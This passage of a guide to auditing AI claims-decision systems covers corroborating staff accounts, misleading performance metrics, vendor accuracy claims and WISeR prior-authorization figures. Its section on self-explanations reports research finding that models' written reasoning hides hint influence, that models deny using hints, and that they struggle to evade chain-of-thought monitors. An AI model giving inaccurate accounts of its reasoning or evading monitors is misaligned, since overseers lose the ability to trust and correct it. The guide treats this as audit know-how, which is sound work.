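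The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that managers have a constructive process for reviewing and responding to staff feedback, and that senior staff spend some time in frontline roles. For a claims review, this means that any employee should be able to contact the reviewer directly, without a manager's permission and without giving a name. An anonymous channel works better if the reviewer can reply through it, because the first message often leaves out the claim numbers or dates needed to check it.

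The reviewer should tell the employee what they checked and found. If the reviewer decides not to investigate, they should record the reason, and the employee should be able to take the matter to the audit committee. The employee must be free to go to a regulator at any point. Vendor staff need the same access, which the insurer may have to write into the contract. Former employees may have signed confidentiality agreements, so the company should confirm in writing that they can talk to the reviewer.

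The reviewer can also look for warnings that staff have already given. Taylor wrote to a help desk, and most insurers have something similar. A search of old tickets, complaints and exit interviews may turn up a fault that several people reported separately without anyone connecting the reports.

### Turning a statement into a test

AS 1105, the audit evidence standard for auditors of US public companies, states that *inquiry* of company staff does not by itself provide enough evidence to conclude that a control works. Inquiry means asking people who are likely to know. Auditors also need *corroboration*, which means checking a statement against evidence that the speaker does not control.

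*A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (Lam, Davidovic and colleagues, 2024) suggests interviews to help auditors understand a system at the start. The auditors then judge the system on evidence, against fixed criteria. A claims reviewer should follow the same rule, much as examiners are expected to under NAIC's Supplement, and apply it as strictly to a manager's reassurance as to an adjuster's complaint.

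Staff can honestly repeat something that is wrong. In an email to a superior, a Robodebt manager wrote that the department averaged incomes only as a last resort. At the Royal Commission, she agreed that this was incorrect and said, "It was the way that it was described to me", according to The New Daily (2022). The reviewer should ask whether an interviewee saw something or heard about it. If five adjusters report the same fault but all heard about it from one colleague, the reviewer has only one source.

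Some staff mislead reviewers on purpose. In 2017, the Commonwealth Ombudsman, an outside watchdog, investigated Robodebt and found that it complied with the law. The National Anti-Corruption Commission has since found that a senior official, Serena Wilson, intentionally misled the Ombudsman. One issue was legal advice from 2014 that cast doubt on the averaging, which the Ombudsman received with an explanation that the advice concerned a different proposal. The Royal Commission found that this explanation was false, and that officials had deliberately withheld the lawyers' instructions, which would have shown that it was false. A reviewer who is told that an awkward document no longer applies should ask for the papers that would prove it.

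If an adjuster says that managers discourage overrides, the best corroboration may be in emails, meeting slides or the bonus scheme rather than the claims log. Senate investigators studying the three largest Medicare Advantage insurers reviewed more than 280,000 pages of documents, including company emails and strategy papers (Blumenthal, 2025). *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) lists staff interviews alongside incident records and internal test results. The paper is about companies that develop the most advanced AI models, but a claims reviewer needs the same combination.

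In an invented example, an adjuster tells the reviewer that when the model denies a claim the team would pay, they change the patient's mobility code and run the claim again. This avoids the manager's signature that an override needs.

If that is true, the log should contain claims that the model scored twice, with a changed code but no new document between the two scores. Some of these changes will be honest corrections of typing errors. But typing errors should be about as common just below the denial threshold of 0.80 as just above it, so the reviewer compares how often codes changed on each side.

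| First score (all figures invented) | Claims | Code changed and claim rerun, with no new document | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 to 0.79 | 1,500 | 15 | 1% |
| 0.80 to 0.84 | 2,000 | 200 | 10% |

All 200 claims in the second row scored below 0.80 on the second run, and adjusters paid them. This supports the adjuster's account but doesn't prove it, because people may look harder for typing errors when the model recommends denial. The reviewer takes a random sample of 60 of these claims and compares each new code with the medical records. The records support the change in 12 claims and contradict it in 48, or 80%. This suggests that about 160 of the 200 changes were wrong, with a plausible range of about 135 to 175.

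These 160 claims were really overrides, and adding them to the 200 in the log raises the override rate from 4% to about 7%. If reference decisions show that all 160 claims deserved payment, the model made about 1,060 wrong denial recommendations rather than 900, and adjusters caught 32% of them (340) rather than 20%.

But the adjusters caught these mistakes by putting false information into patients' files, and a model retrained on those claims would learn from it. The insurer should correct the codes and make overrides easier. If it punishes the adjusters first, they probably won't tell the next reviewer how they get around the model.

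If the log keeps only the last run of each claim, the search will find no changed codes, even if every adjuster changes them daily. The reviewer should then report that they could not test the adjuster's account, not that it was wrong. They may still be able to test it another way. If adjusters are changing codes to keep claims under the threshold, an unusually large number of claims should score 0.78 or 0.79, and the reviewer can read those files first.

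## How far can reported performance figures be relied on?

Reviewers should check performance figures as carefully as they check an adjuster's account against the log, because whoever decided what to count often gains from a good result. Most figures in a claims review come from the system owner and the vendor. The AI system may also generate an account of its own performance, such as a reason for a recommendation or a confidence percentage.

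### Four figures from the same quarter

The system owner at the invented insurer could report any of the figures below, and the arithmetic would be correct each time.

| Invented figure | Calculation | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| 97.5% "accuracy" | 4,680 of 4,800 denials not reversed | How many denials stand, including those that nobody challenged |
| 96% agreement | 4,800 of 5,000 denial recommendations accepted | How often adjusters do what the model recommends |
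| 50% reversal rate | 120 of 240 appeals won | How often people who appeal succeed |
| 15% wrong-denial rate | 60 of 400 sampled denials | How often the insurer denies a claim it should have paid |

The first figure should not be called accuracy, because it counts all 4,560 people who never appealed as correctly denied. It can rise when claimants are worse off. Suppose the insurer moves its appeal form to a web page that is hard to find, and only half as many people appeal. If half of them still win, reversals fall from 120 to 60 and "accuracy" rises to 98.75%, although the insurer still wrongly denies about 720 claims.

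The agreement figure is useful for planning staff time, and the reversal rate might help a claimant decide whether to appeal, but neither shows how many denials were wrong.

Only the 15% figure is based on comparing the denials with what qualified people would have decided. It is also the least precise of the four, because it comes from a sample and the readers make mistakes. The other three are exact counts, so they look more reliable in a board paper, but a board that wants to know about wrong denials should still prefer the 15% estimate. The report can print all four figures with their calculations so that nobody confuses them.

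### How a figure can improve while the model stays the same

The calculation date can make a large difference. If the system owner calculates the first figure on 1 July, when only 40 of the 120 successful appeals have finished, it comes to 99.2%. A fair comparison gives every quarter's denials the same time to go through appeal, perhaps six months.

Excluding cases can improve the reported figure even more. Suppose the system owner leaves out 1,200 denials for missing documents, on the grounds that the hospitals were at fault. If 360 of the 720 wrong denials are in that group, the wrong-denial rate for the rest falls to 360 out of 3,600, or 10%. This seemingly reasonable exclusion also removes claims like the hip-fracture case, where the insurer was at fault.

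The system owner can also move the threshold. About 900 (18%) of the model's 5,000 denial recommendations were wrong. Suppose 1,800 of the 5,000 scored between 0.80 and 0.85, and 580 of those were wrong. If the threshold rises to 0.85, the model makes 3,200 denial recommendations and gets 320 (10%) wrong. The model is no better at judging claims than before. Claimants may still benefit, but that depends on what adjusters do with the 1,800 claims that now reach them without a recommendation.

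A measure also becomes less reliable once people's pay depends on it. Suppose a claims manager gets a bonus if adjusters decide 95% of claims within ten days, and the clock restarts whenever an adjuster asks for another document. Some adjusters will ask for documents they don't need on day nine to restart the clock. The reviewer can check for this by counting requests by day, since there is no medical reason for them to jump on day nine. The time from the first submission to the payment or denial letter is harder to manipulate.

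### Why self-reported figures are still useful

Reading 400 denials takes 300 hours, but a computer can calculate the agreement rate every night with almost no effort. If the system owner calculates a figure like this the same way every week, it can reveal a change long before the next full review, even if its level is a poor guide to whether decisions are right.

In the invented quarter, adjusters override about 15 denial recommendations a week. If they override only 3 in one week, chance is very unlikely to explain the drop. The reviewer might discover that a manager has started requiring a signature for every override. An estimate from a yearly sample could not have shown which week this happened.

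Performance figures can be compared over time only if their definition stays the same. If it has to change, the system owner should recalculate a few earlier quarters under the new definition, so that nobody mistakes the change in counting for a change in performance. Bad results reported by a system owner also deserve more trust than good ones, because people rarely invent figures that make them look worse.

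### What vendors claimed and what tests found

Vendors often have real test results to support their figures, but the test cases may differ from the buyer's. A well-documented example is a model sold by Epic, a US company that makes software for hospital records. The model warns staff when a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

Epic's own documents reported an *AUC* of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis model. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and found an AUC of 0.63. At an alert setting within the range Epic recommended,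 the model missed 67% of patients with sepsis. It still raised alerts in 18% of all stays, and only 12% of those alerts were for patients with sepsis.

Epic objected that the researchers had not tuned the model to the hospital, as customers should before using it. In October 2022, STAT reported that Epic had changed the model, adopted a more widely accepted definition of when sepsis begins, and begun advising hospitals to train the model on their own patients' data before using it. If a model needs local training to work well, its results at other hospitals are a weak guide to how it will perform at a new one.

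Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, found that the Epic model had an AUC of 0.62 on predictions made before patients met the criteria for sepsis. Some of those predictions came after doctors had started treatment, and without them the model did about as well as guessing. Part of its apparent accuracy came from signs that doctors already suspected sepsis.

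The same kind of leak can inflate a claims model's test results. If adjusters enter a certain code only after they decide to deny a claim, a model tested on closed claims can infer the denial from that code. It will do much worse on new claims, where the code is still blank. The insurer should ask the vendor when each input in the test data became available.

The case of Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, is about the definition of an error. Pieces sold hospitals a generative AI product that summarises patients' conditions and treatment, much as some claims tools summarise medical files. It advertised a "severe hallucination rate" (the rate at which the AI made up something serious) of less than 1 in 100,000. In September 2024, the Texas attorney general announced a settlement and said the company's figures were probably inaccurate, but he did not publish a tested rate for comparison.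 Pieces denied wrongdoing and said it had represented its rate accurately.

The settlement included no fine, but it requires Pieces to explain what such a metric means and how the company calculates it, or to have an independent auditor substantiate it. A buyer could have worked out how much evidence the advertised rate needed. By the rule of three, to be 95% confident that the rate is below 1 in 100,000, somebody would have to check about 300,000 randomly chosen summaries and find no severe errors. At five minutes each, that would take 25,000 hours. The result would also depend on who decides which errors are severe. A summary that leaves out a surgeon's letter might not count as an error, because the AI made nothing up.

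Workado advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate. In a complaint announced in April 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission alleged that independent testing had found it 53% accurate on general-purpose text, because the underlying model had learned to classify academic writing. Workado settled without admitting or denying the allegations. The commission's order, made final that August, bars the company from making claims about accuracy unless it has reliable evidence.

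An insurer could have the same problem with a fraud model that a vendor developed on car-repair bills and now sells for dental claims. Under draft version 7.0 of the NAIC's Supplement, examiners may ask how an insurer gets enough evidence from a vendor to monitor a model's risks, according to Legal 500.

### Approval rates in Medicare's WISeR pilot

An approval rate is even easier to misread than an accuracy figure, because it measures only how often requests are approved. WISeR, the pilot of AI in prior authorization for traditional Medicare, has produced several approval rates since it began in January 2026.

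The official figures come partly from a lawsuit. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, sued the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, and obtained internal status reports. These show that two vendors denied over 20,000 requests in the first three months, and that one of them, Virtix, denied more than it approved. HEALTH CARE un-covered, which campaigns against the pilot, reports that one contractor in Washington, the state Virtix covers, had approved 47% of the requests it had decided by 30 March.

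Other rates look much better. PYMNTS's *Medicare Tests AI Prior Authorization in Six States* reports that Cohere Health, the vendor in Texas, approved about 62% of requests on the first submission and 84% after physician review. In slides for Ohio doctors, published as the Ohio State Medical Association's *CMS WISeR Program* (2026), the vendor Innovaccer said it approved about 80% of cases.

| State and vendor | Approval rate | What the rate counts |
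|---|---|---|
| Washington, Virtix | 47% | Decisions up to 30 March |
| Texas, Cohere Health | 62% | Requests approved on the first submission |
| Texas, Cohere Health | 84% | Requests approved after physician review |
| Ohio, Innovaccer | About 80% | "Cases", with no further definition |

The Ohio slides show that the 80% approval figure cannot refer to all cases. Innovaccer had logged 45,000 cases since May. It had dismissed about 22% of them, for example because the treatment was outside the pilot, and was still waiting for medical records on about 15%. With 80% approved, the shares would add up to 117%. If the 80% covers only decided cases, and Innovaccer had decided all the remaining ones, then it had approved about 22,700 of 28,350, or about half of all the cases it had logged.

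The two Texas rates also leave open whether a physician reviews doubtful requests before or after Cohere sends a refusal. If the review comes first, doctors receive a refusal only 16% of the time. If it comes afterward, 38% of requests are refused at first and more than half of those are later approved, but those patients wait longer and some doctors might give up. The 62% is only an estimate by federal and company officials, according to HEALTH CARE un-covered's *AI Gatekeepers in Medicare*.

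Definitions can also change during a programme. CMS clarified the rules for partial approvals and dismissals on 27 February, according to the version history in its *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026), so a vendor's January rate may not be comparable with its March rate.

Even if they were perfectly defined, these rates would not show whether the decisions were right. According to EFF, Innovaccer told CMS about a month before the launch that it would approve every request automatically until its software was ready. An approval rate of 100% would then have meant that nobody was checking the requests. A rate of 47% could be correct if more than half of the requests failed Medicare's coverage rules, which is possible because CMS chose services it suspects of waste and fraud.

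*AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* (Hanson, 2026) describes a letter of 17 March in which CMS told Virtix about "denial patterns that raise questions". Hanson adds that the agency's letters to vendors do not establish that patients lost necessary care. CMS released no written reply from Virtix.

The same denial rate can also look high or low depending on what it is compared with. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 50 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2023* gives a denial rate of 6.4% for Medicare Advantage and 28.8% for traditional Medicare, which required prior authorization for only a few services. A WISeR vendor that denied 20% of requests would look strict compared with Medicare Advantage and lenient compared with traditional Medicare, but neither comparison is fair unless the services are similar.

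According to its *WISeR Model Payment Methodology*, CMS measures correctness by auditing whether the vendors' decisions follow the coverage rules, and it can cut a vendor's pay for inaccurate or late decisions. The records that EFF lists include a guide to these audits and data on the number and speed of decisions, but no audit results, which would be far more useful than another approval rate.

Vendors earn money from denials that stand, which makes the audits especially important. CMS argues that its design discourages wrong denials because a clinician must review every one, doctors can resubmit requests without limit, and vendors aren't paid for overturned denials. But KFF found that people appealed only 6.4% of denied prior authorization reviews in traditional Medicare in 2022. Resubmissions should catch more mistakes than appeals alone, but a denial can still stand because the doctor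 or patient gave up. EFF found that a low quality score reduces a vendor's payments by only 5–10%.

### When the system explains itself

A language model that recommends denying a claim can write a fluent explanation for it. To test whether such explanations give the real reasons, researchers change something in the question and check whether the explanation mentions the change.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) asked models multiple-choice questions first without a hint and then with one, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours a certain answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had almost certainly influenced it. The reasoning that Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote before answering mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek R1's did in 39%. In the others, the reasoning usually gave a different justification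 for the answer.

Asking the model directly may not help. In *Reasoning Models Will Blatantly Lie About Their Reasoning*, Walden (2026) found in a similar test that models denied relying on hints even when asked about unusual content in the question. A claims reviewer doesn't need to decide whether the models were lying to conclude that their denials were poor evidence of whether they had used the hints.

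The mismatch also appears when the model is given no hint. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced the calculations inside Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the size of the sum while another worked out the last digit. The model got the right answer, but when the researchers asked how, it gave the plausible but inaccurate explanation that it had added the units and carried the one, as children learn to do at school.

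How often this happens depends heavily on the model and the task. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) asked models paired questions, such as whether X is bigger than Y and whether Y is bigger than X. Some models answered yes to both and wrote a plausible argument each time. The researchers found clear signs of this in 13% of question pairs for GPT-4o mini but only 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning. So the high failure rates in the hint experiments may not apply to ordinary questions.

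There is also good reason to trust a model's written reasoning more when the model needs it to reach an answer. Emmons, Jenner and colleagues (2025) found in *When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* that when problems were too hard to solve without writing out the steps, models had difficulty hiding what they were doing. A claims model may need written steps to calculate a benefit over several pay periods, but it probably doesn't need them for a one-line judgment such as "not medically necessary".

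Most of these experiments used models that developers have since replaced, so an insurer should test the model it runs. As an example with invented figures, suppose the reviewer takes 200 claims that the model recommended paying and adds a note to each file saying that an earlier adjuster favoured denial. The model now recommends denial for 40 of them, compared with 4 when the reviewer reruns the unchanged files. The explanation mentions the note in only 10 of the 40. The note evidently affects the recommendations, and an adjuster who reads the explanations would usually not find this out.

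A model's stated confidence needs a similar test. If it is at least 95% for 200 of the sampled denials, and the reference decisions show that 24 of those denials were wrong, the model was right only 88% of the time. The insurer could still use the percentages to decide which claims to check first, provided that the model is wrong more often when its stated confidence is lower.

The model's explanations belong in the decision record because adjusters and claimants act on them, and reviewers can check the facts in them against the file. In the hip-fracture case, checking the model's stated reason would lead a reviewer to the skipped page, even if that reason didn't describe how the model reached its score. But an explanation shouldn't count as proof of what caused a recommendation, and one that never mentions race is no evidence that race had no influence. The reviewer can learn much more about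 the cause by changing the relevant details in the file and running the model on it again.

### Checking a figure, from the weakest check to the strongest

*Reading the definition* takes perhaps an hour and is enough to show that the 97.5% isn't a measure of accuracy. The reviewer needs to know what the figure counts, what it divides by, which cases it leaves out, which dates it covers and who decided what was correct.

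Processing times need the same care, because a time measured only to the vendor's decision leaves out any wait for the decision letter. In a letter about WISeR from the Office of Rep. Suzan DelBene (2026), lawmakers asked CMS to report separately the time until the vendor decides, the time from that decision until the doctor receives a tracking number for the request, and the total. In February, CMS told the New Jersey vendor, Genzeon, that 459 cases were still waiting for a decision letter, some for as long as 23 days, according to Hanson. Genzeon took full responsibility and said that it had fixed most of the causes.

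A reviewer can ask for one row of data per claim and try to reproduce the figure. This can reveal arithmetic mistakes and cases that the figure leaves out, such as the overrides that adjusters disguised as code changes. But if the data marks every unappealed denial as correct, the reviewer will also get 97.5%, because recomputing can't correct a bad standard.

The data the reviewer receives matters a great deal. Zaccour, Binns and Rocher (2025), in *Access Denied*, simulated audits that looked for differences between racial groups in two models, one predicting reoffending among people on parole in Georgia and the other predicting who had public health insurance in New York. The researchers first measured the gap with good data, then introduced data problems that real auditors often face. They were considering outside auditors, but an internal reviewer who depends on a vendor's data is in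 much the same position.

The first problem was that small samples could show the wrong group as disadvantaged. When the true gap between groups was seven percentage points, this happened in over 10% of samples of 1,000 people and 25% of samples of 500. It was very unlikely when the gap was large, but estimates from small samples could still be far from the gap's true size.

Missing information could do as much damage. Removing two or three of the least important inputs made the results for the health insurance model unreliable, because the auditor had to run the model on incomplete files. Removing inputs does not distort the estimated gap between groups if the data already include the model's original outputs. Blank values were harmful when they affected only one group. When 1% of values were missing for the disadvantaged group, only about 72% of the estimates stayed within the range from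 the complete data. The reviewer should therefore ask for the model's original outputs along with the claims, and count the missing values in each group before comparing results.

Synthetic data, which software generates to resemble real records without copying any person's record, was the worst option. Zaccour and colleagues found that it consistently hid differences between groups. Data from one generator suggested equal treatment whether the real gap was large or small. A vendor may offer synthetic claims to protect patients, but a reviewer should not use them to test for unequal treatment.

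Simple counts of right and wrong predictions for each group gave surprisingly reliable results, even with random noise added to protect privacy, unless the sample was small or the noise extreme. In 2021, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights used only tables of such counts to examine a fraud model for childcare benefits, and its analysis served as evidence of indirect discrimination. But auditors can't use the tables to investigate new questions. If the tables cover race but not age, for example, somebody else has to produce another table.

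These simulations treated the recorded outcomes as the truth. A claims reviewer would still need reference decisions, even with complete data.

Some insurers may be unable to get case-level data at all. Think Global Health's *AI-Driven Pilot Program Delays Access to Care for Americans* reports that two WISeR vendors, when asked about their work, referred the publication to CMS as the holder of the data. An insurer should make sure its contract gives its own reviewer access to every decision the vendor makes on its behalf.

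*The reviewer should test the model on fresh claims.* These should have arrived after the vendor finished the version under test, so that the model can't have learned from them. The reviewer chooses them at random and keeps them from the vendor, who could otherwise adjust the model to fit. Qualified readers then make the reference decisions. If a vendor advertises 95% accuracy and the model gets 60 of 400 fresh claims wrong, the advertised figure doesn't hold for this insurer's claims, though it may have been true of others. This check exposed the gaps at Epic and Workado, and the insurer should repeat it after every major update.

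A reviewer should compare the result with an independent source. Even fresh cases come from the insurer's own systems, which have no record of a patient whose doctor never sent a request. Hospitals can count the treatments they gave up on, and outside appeal bodies keep their own records of the insurer's decisions. If these sources differ from the insurer's figures, the reviewer has learned something that the insurer's data alone could not show.

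HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026) describes an independent study of WISeR by Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett. They used records from more than 2,198 hospitals and 49,300 clinics to compare changes in the six pilot states with changes in the rest of the country over the same period. In the first six months, patients in the pilot states received 15.0% fewer epidural steroid injections for pain, and visits for the other services in the pilot fell by 19.5%. These figures include patients whose doctors decided that a request wasn't worth the trouble, whereas vendors' approval rates leave those patients out.

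However, the study measured how much care people received, not whether the vendors decided correctly. Neprash said the researchers can't yet tell "whether the care not received was wasteful or necessary". To find out, clinicians would have to examine the records of patients who went without treatment, including those for whom nobody filed a request.
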